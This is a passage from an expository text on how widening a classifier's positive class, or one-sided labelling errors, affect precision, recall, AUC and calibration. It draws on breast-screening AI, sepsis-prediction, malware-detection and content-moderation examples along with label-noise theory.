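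*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial AI system on 1,017,208 examinations from 2004 to 2021. These included 5,977 screen-detected cancers (the core cases) and 1,812 interval cancers (the added cases). If the system flags the 3% of examinations with the highest scores (about 30,500), it catches 4,871 of the core cases but only 344 of the added ones, so q is 19%. The recall and AUC below come from the paper, and the other figures follow from its counts.

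| Figure | Screen-detected cancers only | All cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.59% | 0.77% |
| Precision | 16.0% | 17.1% |
| Recall | 81.5% | 67.0% |
| False-positive rate | 2.54% | 2.51% |
| Accuracy | 97.37% | 97.26% |
| AUC | 0.974 | 0.922 |

Every figure moves in the direction that a q of 19% requires. Precision gains only about one percentage point because there are few added cases and the system misses most of them. The fall in AUC implies an AUC of about 0.75 for separating the added cases from the rest, compared with 0.97 for core cases.

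As expected, interval cancers are harder to detect, since by definition screening did not catch them. Both radiologists had scored 226 of the 344 flagged interval cancers as negative. Under the narrow definition, these count as false alarms rather than correct detections. But the broad definition may count misses that no reader of the images could have avoided, because some interval cancers were probably invisible at the time of screening.

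Broadening the positive class lowers a classifier's measured performance more when the classifier is much better at finding core cases than added ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024) applied another commercial system to three consecutive screenings of 116,495 women, two years apart. Radiologists found cancer in 1,265 women at the third screening, and another 342 developed an interval cancer after it. The AUCs below compare each group with the women who had no cancer.

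| Screening | Screen-detected | Interval | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Weighting the two separate AUCs by 1,265 and 342 reproduces the combined figure each time, to two decimal places. The women and the definitions are the same in every row, but the effect of adding the interval cancers changes. It makes no visible difference at the first screening, because the system had little ability to pick out either kind of cancer. It lowers the AUC by 0.04 at the third, because by then the system was excellent at picking out the other kind but only moderate at picking out interval cancers.

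Broadening the positive class can also shrink the apparent benefit of an upgrade. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a third system on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, with 737 screen-detected and 200 interval cancers. The newer version gave its top score to 689 of the screen-detected cancers, up from 642, but to 89 of the interval cancers, down from 90. If the top score counts as a flag, recall rose by 6.4 percentage points under the narrow definition (screen-detected cancers only) and by 4.9 under the broad one (both types). AUC rose by 0.027 (from 0.949 to 0.976) under the narrow definition and by 0.020 (from 0.908 to 0.928) under the broad one.

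### One sepsis model, three definitions

Sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, has no single test. Hospitals identify it by applying rules to their records, and the rules differ. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated one model under three of these rules.

The model was version 2 of a widely used sepsis predictor from Epic, which makes health-record software. The Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts had trained it on about 250,000 of their own patient encounters from 2023. Between March and August 2024, it gave every adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff did not see the scores, so the model could not influence treatment, and its settings stayed fixed. Dutta and colleagues analysed 198,494 encounters.

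The Sepsis-3 definition, common in research, requires organ dysfunction in patients with a suspected infection. SEP-1, the basis for hospital quality reporting in the United States, combines organ dysfunction with signs of inflammation throughout the body. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

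| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive encounters | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Incidence | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Which sepsis definition the model performed best on depends on the measure. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which did have the highest area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall. However, a random ranking would score roughly the incidence on this measure, so more common outcomes have a higher baseline. The model scored about 13 times as high as a random ranking for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for ASE. The AUC was also highest for SEP-1, followed by Sepsis-3 and ASE, so the model was best at ranking SEP-1 cases.

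Precision at a fixed threshold depends even more directly on incidence. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of encounters, or about 42,000, with a recall of 82.4% and a precision of 11.4% under Sepsis-3. If those flags had included every SEP-1 case, precision under SEP-1 would still have been only about 5.6%, and the equivalent ceiling for ASE is about 9.2%. Sepsis-3 therefore had to have the highest precision at this threshold. Dutta and colleagues also report a precision of 6.8% for SEP-1, but this is above the 5.6% ceiling, so it must come from a different threshold and can't be compared directly with the 11.4%.

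The calibration errors seem to reflect little besides incidence. To compute this kind of error, one groups cases by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of positives in each group, and averages the gaps. If the scores are too high in every group, the error equals the average score minus the incidence. Adding the incidence back to each reported error gives 0.079, 0.082 and 0.080, as one would expect from a single model whose scores average about 0.08 and are too high in every group. Sepsis-3 has the lowest error because more patients meet its definition, which brings the observed frequencies closer to the scores.

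The comparison still does not isolate the effect of broadening, because the definitions are not all nested. ASE had far more cases than SEP-1 overall, but among patients who went home from the emergency department, 44 met SEP-1 and only 6 met ASE, so neither definition contains the other. Other data show that ASE and Sepsis-3 are not nested either. *External validity of Adult Sepsis Event's simplified eSOFA criteria* covered 1,716 hospital patients with infections in Beijing. Of these, 935 met Sepsis-3 and 573 met the organ-dysfunction criteria of ASE, but only 475 met both. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* found that 52.2% of 10,175 Sepsis-3 patients also met ASE.

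The model's AUC is higher for Sepsis-3 (0.89) than for the less common ASE (0.85). If Sepsis-3 had only added cases to ASE, the model would have needed an AUC of about 0.97 to separate the added cases from the non-cases, far better than it achieved on the ASE cases. A simpler explanation is that switching to Sepsis-3 also removes some ASE cases that the model ranked badly. The move from SEP-1 to Sepsis-3 looks more like a broadening, since the AUC falls from 0.94 to 0.89, but the published counts don't show whether every SEP-1 case also meets Sepsis-3.

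The model was also trained on Sepsis-3 labels, the most inclusive of the three, whereas classifier A was trained on the narrow class and then tested on the broad one. Its training positives already included many of the "added" cases, so the model's results probably understate how much recall and AUC a narrowly trained model would lose.

The scores also differed somewhat between definitions, because Dutta and colleagues graded each encounter by the model's highest score before the patient first met the definition in question. The median time from arrival to meeting the definition was 5.8 hours for SEP-1, 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 1.7 hours for ASE. The score therefore had the most time to rise under SEP-1 and the least under ASE, which may explain part of the difference in AUC.

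The highest and lowest AUCs differ by 0.09, which is large, but AUC can vary as much between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version of the model at four American health systems, all under Sepsis-3, and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Each system had tuned its own copy, so both the patients and the models differed. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) found that average AUCs across 36 studies varied with the definition, but the models and hospitals also changed with the definition. Dutta and colleagues' design avoids this problem. A table showing how many encounters met each combination of the three definitions, and how many of those the model flagged at one threshold, would separate the cases that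 each change of definition adds from those it removes.

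## Classifiers retrained on a wider definition

Classifier A learned to find threats, and it will keep flagging only what it learned to flag even after the platform broadens its definition of a positive. To catch hostile messages as well, the platform can train a new classifier, B, on labels that also mark those messages as positive. B's error rates will differ from A's old ones both because B flags different messages and because the reference labels have changed.

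### What a perfect classifier would do

Broadening the class can raise η(x) but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a classifier whose scores equal η(x) exactly therefore flags everything it flagged before and possibly more. For example, counting taunts as positive raised η(x) for messages reading "See you after school" from 0.3 to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, this classifier did not flag these messages before and now flags all of them.

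Recall on the core cases therefore cannot fall. Precision under the narrow definition cannot rise, because the newly flagged cases all have a narrow η(x) at or below the threshold that the previously flagged cases exceeded. Precision under the broad definition can rise or fall.

This assumes that the threshold stays fixed, but there are seemingly sensible reasons to change it. Suppose missing a threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while missing a merely hostile message, such as an insult, is only as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for threats alone was 1/10. Averaged over 100 threats and 300 merely hostile messages, a miss is now three times as bad as a false alarm, so the platform might raise the threshold to 1/4. A message with a 15% chance of being a threat and a 5% chance of being merely hostile would then lose its flag. This would be a mistake, because if a false alarm counts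 as 1, ignoring the message has an expected loss of 9 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.4, while flagging it has an expected loss of 0.8. If the platform weighted the two kinds of miss separately instead of averaging them, every message that deserved a flag under the narrow definition would still deserve one.

The threshold also has to rise if reviewers can read only a fixed number of messages a day, and the ranking then determines which messages they read. Suppose messages like "I know where you park" are threats half the time and innocent the other half, while a certain kind of rant is a threat 10% of the time and merely hostile 80% of the time. A perfect narrow classifier scores them 0.5 and 0.1. A perfect broad classifier scores them 0.5 and 0.9, so reviewers working down the list now reach the rants first. Politely worded threats also rank below threats full of swearing, because the score now measures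 how likely a message is to be threatening *or* hostile. Training on the broad labels doesn't teach a classifier to rank threats above insults, since both count as positive.

### Why a trained model may lose core cases

Real classifiers estimate η(x) from a limited number of examples, using a formula that may be too simple. An extreme case is a classifier that can check for only one feature. Suppose it has two to choose from:

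| Message contains | Threats (100) | Hostile (300) | Neither (9,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a violent verb | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| an insulting word | 40 | 250 | 50 |

Under the narrow definition, flagging violent verbs produces 70 errors (20 misses and 50 false alarms) and flagging insulting words produces 360. Under the broad definition, flagging violent verbs produces 310 errors and flagging insulting words produces 160, because three quarters of the positives are now hostile messages. Retraining therefore switches the classifier from verbs to insults, which minimizes total errors but lowers recall on threats from 80% to 40%.

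A more flexible model could use both features, but it can still learn the core cases less well because they are now a minority of the positive class. When positives are rare, builders often weight the training errors so that both classes count equally. Each threat then counts as much as 99 negatives under the narrow definition (9,900/100) but only 24 under the broad one (9,600/400). With this lower weight, the model may no longer learn to detect an unusual kind of threat that has only five examples in the training data.

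Age estimation shows how often trained models break the ordering in practice, because people over 30 are a subset of people over 20. Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, trained networks to classify, for each possible age, whether the person in a photograph is older than that. In the standard design, these yes-or-no questions share most of the network but each has its own final weights, so the network can classify someone as over 30 but not over 20. Across three collections of photographs, these networks averaged between 0.8 and 2.3 contradictions per face, with more on faces whose age they got wrong. Each face involved 25 to 54 questions, so most of the answers were still in the right order.

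A footnote in the same paper explains the simplest way this can happen. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve, and two such curves with different slopes must cross somewhere. Suppose the narrow model's curve rises steeply with the number of violent words and the broad model's rises gently. A message with four violent words might then get a 98% probability of being a threat but only a 95% probability of being a threat or hostile, which is impossible because every threat is also in the broader class. Both models flag the message at a threshold of 0.5, but only the narrow model flags it at a threshold between the two scores.

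Cao and colleagues' remedy, CORAL, uses the same weights for every question and lets only a constant differ. They prove that training then puts the constants in the right order. The contradictions disappeared, and on one collection the average error fell from 2.83 to 2.64 years. However, CORAL ranks cases the same way under every definition, which suits age but not threats and insults if different signs indicate each.

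*Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) introduces another method, CORN. On the platform, CORN would estimate the probability that a message is positive under the broad definition, then the probability that such a message is a threat, and multiply the two. The product is the overall probability that the message is a threat, and it can't exceed the first probability. CORN also gives reviewers a separate score for threats, which deals with the problem of rants at the top of the list.

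### Classifier B

Classifier B is an ordinary retrained model with no such safeguards. On the 10,000 messages, it flags 90 threats, 240 hostile messages and 192 that are neither, or 522 in all. Each classifier can be graded under each definition, which gives four cells:

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (trained on narrow labels) | precision 27.0%, recall 80% | precision 67.6%, recall 50% |
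| Classifier B (trained on broad labels) | precision 17.2%, recall 90% | precision 63.2%, recall 82.5% |

A platform that changes its definition and its classifier together will normally publish only the top left cell, followed by the bottom right one, so its reported precision rises from 27% to 63%. That rise comes entirely from the wider definition, since B is less precise than A under either definition. Relabelling alone would have raised A's precision by about 40 points, and switching to B lowered precision by about four points.

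Reported recall is misleading in the opposite direction because it understates the effect of retraining. It rises only from 80% for A under the narrow definition to 82.5% for B under the broad one. Under the broad definition, A's recall would have been 50%, so retraining raised it by 32.5 points.

Despite its lower precision, B is the better classifier for the platform's new purpose as long as a miss is at least three quarters as bad as a false alarm. Under the broad definition, it avoids 130 more misses than A and raises 96 more false alarms. For finding threats alone, it avoids only ten more misses and raises 216 more false alarms, so a missed threat would have to be nearly 22 times as bad as a false alarm for B to be better. B also flags 76% more messages than A. If the platform raised B's threshold until it flagged only 296, as A does, B's precision under the broad definition would probably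 rise and might well exceed A's.

B flags more messages of every kind than A, as a perfect classifier would, but we can't tell from these counts whether it kept all of A's flags. It could have dropped five of the 80 threats that A caught and found 15 of the 20 that A missed. To find out, someone has to list the messages that A flagged and B did not. The list has at most 296 messages, and any threats on it are ones the platform used to catch.

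### Borderline additions

Whether a wider class is harder to learn depends on which examples the classifier must now tell apart. Under the narrow definition, a classifier must distinguish threats from insults, and 120 of A's 216 false alarms were insults it mistook for threats. Under the broad definition, it no longer has to make that distinction but must separate hostile messages from ordinary ones.

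*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies a boundary much like the one between threats and insults. It uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social-media posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The paper singles out the posts that some workers labelled hate speech and the others labelled offensive. Broadening the positive class to "hate speech or offensive" would make all of these posts unanimous positives.

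Malware is a harder case, because the added apps are closer to the harmless ones. Researchers often label apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through more than 65 antivirus scanners, and call an app malicious if at least a certain number of scanners flag it. Lowering that number broadens the class, since every app that met the higher threshold still qualifies. According to *MH-1M* (Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025), a file with only one or two flags may be a false positive, whereas researchers generally consider one with eight or more to be real malware.

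Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, rebuilt two collections of Android apps with minimums of 15, 4 and 2 flags for an app to count as malicious, and retrained their classifiers each time. They matched the number of malicious apps per month, so a change in the base rate can't explain the results. On the first collection, the F1 score of their strongest classifier, averaged over the test period, was 0.84 with a minimum of 15, 0.83 with 4 and 0.77 with 2. In the last 18 months of the data, the scores were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68. On the second collection they were 0.50, 0.46 and 0.45, and the differences were not significant. *Detecting Android Malware* (2024) reports nine similar experiments with another model. That model's scores rose as the class narrowed, and were highest when malware meant eight or more flags.

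*LAMDA* (2025) reports an apparent counterexample. It describes a collection of about a million Android apps and four types of detector, each retrained on malware with exactly 4 flags, exactly 5, and so on up to 13. On test data from the same period as the training data, one detector's F1 score was 0.85 with 4 flags and 0.84 with 13, with no clear trend in between, and the paper concludes that the cut-off hardly matters. But the number of harmless apps stayed at 638,475 while the malware became scarcer. By the paper's counts, about 45,000 apps had exactly 4 flags and about 12,400 had exactly 12, so the base rate fell from 6.6% to 1.9%. Rarer positives normally lower precision and therefore F1, so the apps with many flags may well have been easier to recognise, with their scarcity hiding the difference. The paper's plots of the features also suggest this, since malware with few flags overlaps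 heavily with harmless apps.

None of these studies measures the full effect of broadening, because they all leave out apps that have some flags but too few to count as malware. If malware means at least 15 flags, an app with three should be a negative, but the researchers use only apps with no flags as negatives. In the archive that Chow and colleagues used, a minimum of four flags excludes more than 56% of apps with any flags. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) warns that this practice deprives a model of examples from the border region. It also makes the narrow class look easier than it would be in use, where the doubtful apps must be classified too. If those apps were included as negatives, the narrow classifiers would score lower, and the apparent drop in performance from broadening would shrink or even disappear.

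### Labels that the classifier can compute

A wider class can be far easier to learn if a rule defines the added cases and the classifier's input includes everything the rule uses. Suppose the platform had defined hostile messages as those containing any word from a fixed list. A classifier that takes words as input can learn the list and find all 300 hostile messages. If it otherwise flags the same messages as A (80 threats and 96 that are neither threats nor hostile), it has excellent precision (80%) and recall (95%), even though it finds no more threats than A.

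Much of the research on predicting sepsis has this problem. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a suspected infection and a high enough SOFA score, which rates how badly the organs are failing. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) cites a review of 22 studies, 21 of which labeled patients with a rule of this kind. The models in these studies also received the measurements used in the rule as inputs.

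Hagmann and colleagues demonstrated the effect on records of 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim. The SOFA liver score depends only on blood bilirubin and goes up a step whenever bilirubin passes a fixed level. A simple statistical model with four other blood measurements explained 26% of the variation in the liver score. When bilirubin was added, the model explained 100%, did not use the other four measurements and reproduced the steps of the rule. A neural network trained on all the measurements predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy, against 76% for one trained without bilirubin, which is about the accuracy of always predicting a score of zero.

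For Sepsis-3 itself, the share explained rose from 6% to 98% once the inputs included whether doctors suspected an infection. The SOFA criterion was almost redundant in this unit, because only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had a score below 2. Dropping it would broaden the definition but enlarge the positive class by less than 2%.

A classifier that reproduces a rule is useful only if the rule identifies the right patients. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) asked senior doctors in the same unit to record each day whether they thought a patient had sepsis. The doctors agreed closely with one another (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only weakly with labels computed by the Sepsis-3 rule (0.34 on a similar scale). A model's predictions could therefore match the rule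 almost perfectly and still often differ from the doctors' judgements.

### Three definitions of when sepsis begins

Predicting sepsis before it starts is less circular, since the decisive measurements are still in the future. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, did this with intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Sepsis-3 does not specify when sepsis begins, so researchers variously use the moment the organs deteriorate, the moment doctors suspect an infection, or whichever comes first. Cohen and colleagues trained three types of model on each definition to predict sepsis six hours ahead. Each model's AUC is for the definition it was trained on:

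| Model | Organs deteriorate | Infection suspected | Whichever is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (LGBM) | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Survival model (Cox) | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

The choice of definition changed the AUC by 0 to 6 percentage points, and the choice of model changed it by 1 to 5. Under every definition, the decision trees had the highest AUC and the survival model had the lowest. But a reader who found the trees' 0.829 in one paper and the survival model's 0.844, under a different definition, in another would conclude that the survival model was better.

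Part of the gap comes from differences in which patients were excluded. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of admission, and the "whichever is first" definition excludes the most people because it gives the earliest start. When they applied its exclusions to all three definitions, the gap between the best and worst definitions shrank from 0.040 to 0.022 for the trees, from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network and from 0.064 to 0.015 for the survival model. For the neural network and the survival model, most of the gap therefore came from leaving out patients who developed sepsis soon after admission.

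Another of their checks comes closer to a true broadening. The main analysis counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had taken a blood culture, but in this check, other kinds of sample also qualified. The AUC fell by between 0.013 and 0.037 for every model under every definition, which suggests that the added patients were harder to predict. However, accepting more kinds of sample can also move the start of sepsis earlier, which again changes who is excluded.

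### Filling the four cells

Cohen and colleagues, like the malware studies, test each classifier against the kind of labels it was trained on. These tests correspond to the top left and bottom right cells of the table for A and B. Separating the effect of retraining from that of relabelling requires at least one more cell.

*Maat* (2020) trained the same malware classifier once on labels that required three scanners and once on labels that required four, then graded both versions on the same hand-labelled apps. On one scan date, the three-scanner version scored 0.28 and the four-scanner version 0.26, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers hardly differed, but this is only a partial test of widening the definition because the two definitions were so close.

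Two content filters from Nvidia are a better match for A and B. *AEGIS* (2024) introduced them along with a set of labelled texts that includes a category for doubtful cases, "Needs Caution". The permissive filter was trained with these cases labelled safe and the defensive one with them labelled unsafe, so the permissive definition of unsafe is nested inside the defensive one. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the defensive version as aiming for the highest recall and the permissive one as aiming to avoid unnecessary blocking. But according to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations always count the doubtful cases as unsafe. They therefore measure errors only against the broad definition, and they penalise the permissive filter for allowing texts it was trained to allow. The follow-up, *Aegis2.0* (2025), trained only a permissive version and left the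 defensive one to future work.

Annotators' votes could also provide nested labels, for instance if a post counted as sexist when any annotator called it sexist rather than when most did. In an experiment that looks similar, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, trained two language models on posts with the majority's label and again with the label that the fewest annotators chose. The share of sexist posts in the test data rose only from 31.5% to 34.3%, but the share flagged rose from 31.5% to 43.4% for one model and from 28.3% to 48.6% for the other.

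Inconsistent labels may explain the classifiers' extra flags better than the slight broadening of the class does. The minority's label differs from the majority's on every post where the annotators disagreed, which was about a third of the posts. Since the number of posts labeled "sexist" rose only slightly, nearly as many posts must have lost that label as gained it. The models were therefore trained on labels that had become inconsistent on all the difficult posts.

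None of these experiments covers all four combinations of training and grading definitions, although the data to do so exist. Bragança and colleagues have published the VirusTotal reports for 1,340,515 apps. A researcher could train one classifier to find apps with at least 15 flags and another to find apps with at least two, keeping all other apps as negatives each time, and then grade both classifiers under both definitions.

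## When the added positives are labelling errors

If Ben is right that the platform still wants only threats, 100 of the 400 positive labels are correct and the other 300 are mistakes on hostile messages. All the mistakes go in one direction, because no threat was labelled negative. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), an overview of the theory, calls this one-sided classification noise.

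Ben may still be able to use these labels to train or grade a classifier for threats, depending mostly on which negatives the readers mislabelled. The theory is simplest and most encouraging if they made their mistakes at random.

### Random mistakes

Suppose every message that isn't a threat has the same chance ρ (the Greek letter rho) of getting a positive label by mistake. A message with features x can then get a positive label in two ways. Either it is a threat, with probability η(x), or it isn't and the reader makes a mistake, with probability ρ × (1 − η(x)). Adding the two gives

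noisy η(x) = η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)) = (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ.

The probability that a message has a positive label rises linearly with the probability that it is a threat. A classifier that learns the noisy probabilities perfectly therefore still ranks the messages in the right order, from least to most likely to be a threat.

Its scores are too high, though, so the threshold has to rise too. η(x) is above 1/2 exactly when the noisy η(x) is above (1 − ρ)/2 + ρ = (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.2, the right threshold is 0.6. A platform that kept it at 0.5 would flag every message with more than a 37.5% chance of being a threat. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) credits Natarajan and colleagues (2013) with a more general formula that also allows for readers who miss some threats. Under that formula, the threshold returns to 1/2 if both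 kinds of mistake are equally likely.

In Ben's data, ρ is 300/9,900, or about 3%. A threshold t becomes (1 − ρ)t + ρ, so 1/2 rises only to 0.515. Low thresholds change much more, with 0.1 rising to 0.127 and 0.01 to 0.04. If the platform wanted to flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being a threat and left its threshold at 0.01, it would flag every message, because even a birthday greeting has a 3% chance of a positive label.

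### Contaminated classes

Labelling errors can also be described by the makeup of each labelled class. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) expands a 2013 paper, by three of the same researchers, that treats each labelled class as a mixture of the two true classes. Later papers call these mixtures mutually contaminated distributions. In Ben's data, 75% of the labelled positives are contaminants and the labelled negatives are pure. The theory requires only that the two contamination shares add up to less than 100%, so it still applies when most positive labels are wrong, if the negative labels are clean enough.

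This description makes the effect on AUC easy to work out. Take a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 for threats, and compare a random labelled positive with a random labelled negative. A quarter of the time the labelled positive is a threat, and it has the higher score with probability 0.95. The rest of the time it is just another random non-threat, and the comparison is a coin flip. The measured AUC is therefore

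0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6125.

An excellent classifier would look barely better than chance on the noisy labels. But every classifier's AUC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the classifier with the highest AUC on the noisy labels also has the highest AUC on the correct ones.

Menon and colleagues prove the same for the balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate. Classifier A misses 20% of threats and flags 2.2% of other messages, so its balanced error is 11.1%. With 300 random labelling errors, its measured balanced error would be 0.25 × 11.1% + 37.5%, or 40.3%.

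The best threshold for balanced error is the base rate. Random mistakes raise the base rate from 1% to 4%, and the straight line above also maps a score of 0.01 to 0.04. Someone with only the noisy labels can therefore flag the right messages by setting the threshold at the noisy base rate, without knowing ρ. Menon and colleagues also prove that balanced error is the only measure for which the noisy base rate is always enough to find the best threshold.

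This has limited use, because few platforms want to minimise balanced error. When 1% of messages are threats, minimising it means flagging every message with more than a 1% chance of being a threat, which treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For any other trade-off, Ben generally has to know how common the labelling errors are.

### Training on the wrong labels

These results concern the number of errors a classifier makes. Training algorithms usually minimise a smoother quantity called a loss, which is small when a case's score fits its label and large when it doesn't. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) reviews later work showing that the choice of loss matters when labels are noisy. The guarantees for balanced error and AUC carry over to a loss if it is symmetric, meaning that a case's loss as a positive and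 its loss as a negative always add up to the same number.

The logistic loss, which logistic regression minimises, is not symmetric, meaning that its values for the two possible labels don't add up to the same total at every score. A message with a score of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 under either label, for a total of 1.39. A message with a score of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05 if labelled positive and 3.00 if labelled negative, for a total of 3.05. Because confident scores have a higher total, wrong labels pull scores towards the middle for reasons unrelated to threats. The sigmoid loss avoids this because its two values always add up to 1. However, a symmetric loss that is never negative can't be convex (bowl-shaped), so training may get stuck at a solution that isn't the best.

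The logistic loss can still work if the model is flexible enough and has enough data to learn the noisy η(x) accurately. Ben then only needs to adjust the threshold. The risk is greatest with simple models, which can fit some cases better only by fitting others worse.

If Ben knows ρ, he can also correct the loss itself. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the formula for mistakes in both directions. For one-sided mistakes it leaves the loss of each labelled positive unchanged, and replaces the loss of each labelled negative with

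(loss as a negative − ρ × loss as a positive) / (1 − ρ).

On average, the subtraction cancels the extra loss from the wrong labels. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 1. With correct labels, classifier A makes 236 errors (20 misses and 216 false alarms). If 300 random non-threats are labelled positive, it appears to miss about 313 positives. Among the 9,600 labelled negatives, it raises about 209 false alarms and leaves the other 9,391 unflagged. The corrected loss on the labelled negatives is (209 − 0.0303 × 9,391)/0.9697, or about −77. Adding the 313 apparent misses gives a total loss of 236, the same as with correct labels.

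Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, derive a similar correction for balanced error and a bound on the estimation error. The bound is inversely proportional to the share of labels that carry information (one minus the two contamination shares) and to the square root of the sample size. With 75% contamination in one class and none in the other, Ben would need 16 times as many labelled messages to get the same bound as with clean labels. If he had several batches of labels from readers of different quality, the weights that minimize the bound would give this contaminated batch a sixteenth of the weight of a clean batch of the same size.

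### Hostile messages are not random negatives

Classifier A flags 40% of the mislabelled messages because they are all hostile, and hostile messages resemble threats. If the labelling mistakes were random, it would flag only about 2% of them.

This is enough to break the guarantee. The rival classifier from the earlier comparison catches 90 threats to classifier A's 80 and raises fewer false alarms. The table shows the balanced error of both under three sets of labels:

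| Labels | Classifier A | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 300 mistakes on random non-threats | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 300 mistakes on the hostile messages | 25.5% | 35.4% |

If the labelling mistakes are random, the rival's lead over classifier A shrinks but doesn't disappear. If they fall on hostile messages, A appears clearly better, because it flags 120 of the mislabelled messages and the rival flags only 30. Ben would then choose A, even though the rival is better at finding threats.

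The loss correction also fails. Applied to the hostile messages with the correct value of ρ, it estimates that classifier A makes 2 errors in 10,000 messages instead of 236. The true figure for the rival is 120, but the correction gives 65, which looks believable.

Ben can check for this problem. If 75% of the labelled positives were random non-threats, even a perfect classifier would have a measured AUC of only 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, apart from sampling error. Under the AUCs assumed earlier, classifier A's measured AUC is 0.88, so if the 75% figure is right, the mistakes can't be random. If they were, its flags would also imply that it caught 197 threats, when there are only 100. The check can't prove that mistakes are random, because non-random mistakes can also produce believable results.

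### When the ranking survives

The 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues allows the chance of a mistake to depend on the case. For one-sided mistakes, write ρ(x) for the chance that a non-threat with features x gets a positive label. A message has a negative label only if it isn't a threat and the reader makes no mistake, so

1 − noisy η(x) = (1 − ρ(x)) × (1 − η(x)).

They prove that the ranking survives under three conditions. First, the chance of a mistake depends on a score that ranks cases in the same order as η(x). Second, mistakes are most common where η(x) is near one half and never become more common as η(x) moves towards 0 or 1. Third, the chance of missing a positive minus the chance of mislabelling a negative never increases as η(x) rises.

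If readers never miss a threat, the third condition means that ρ(x) must never fall as η(x) rises. When η(x) rises and ρ(x) doesn't fall, the right-hand side of the equation gets smaller, so the noisy η(x) rises too. For these one-sided mistakes, the third condition is enough without the second, as long as ρ(x) stays below 1.

Some look-alikes therefore do no harm to the ranking. If readers make more mistakes on messages that are more likely to be threats, the best classifier for their labels still ranks messages correctly. The ranking can fail if readers make mistakes on doubtful messages but are careful with more serious ones. Menon and colleagues give an example in which mistakes occur only where η(x) is at most one half. A version with two kinds of message, 100 of each, shows what happens:

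| Message | Threats | Non-threats that get a positive label | All positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See you at the match" | 40 | 30 of 60 | 70 |
| "Watch your back" | 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |

"Watch your back" is more often a threat, but "See you at the match" more often has a positive label. A classifier that correctly ranks "Watch your back" higher has a true AUC of 0.60 but a measured AUC of 0.45, while one that reverses the order has a true AUC of 0.40 and a measured AUC of 0.55. More data labelled this way would only make Ben more confident in the wrong order.

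The failure is even clearer with ordinary insults, which are very unlikely to be threats. The new readers always label them positive, so an insult can outrank a likely threat, as the rants did in the earlier example.

Accuracy is safe under one kind of case-dependent noise, in which some messages are harder to label than others, but a threat and a non-threat with the same features are equally likely to get the wrong label. If the chance of a mistake is always below one half, η(x) and the noisy η(x) are on the same side of one half, so a flexible classifier trained for accuracy will still learn the right decisions from enough data. Balanced error has no such guarantee here, although it does under class-conditional noise, where accuracy does not. Neither guarantee applies to Ben's data, because his readers made mistakes in only one direction and only on certain messages.

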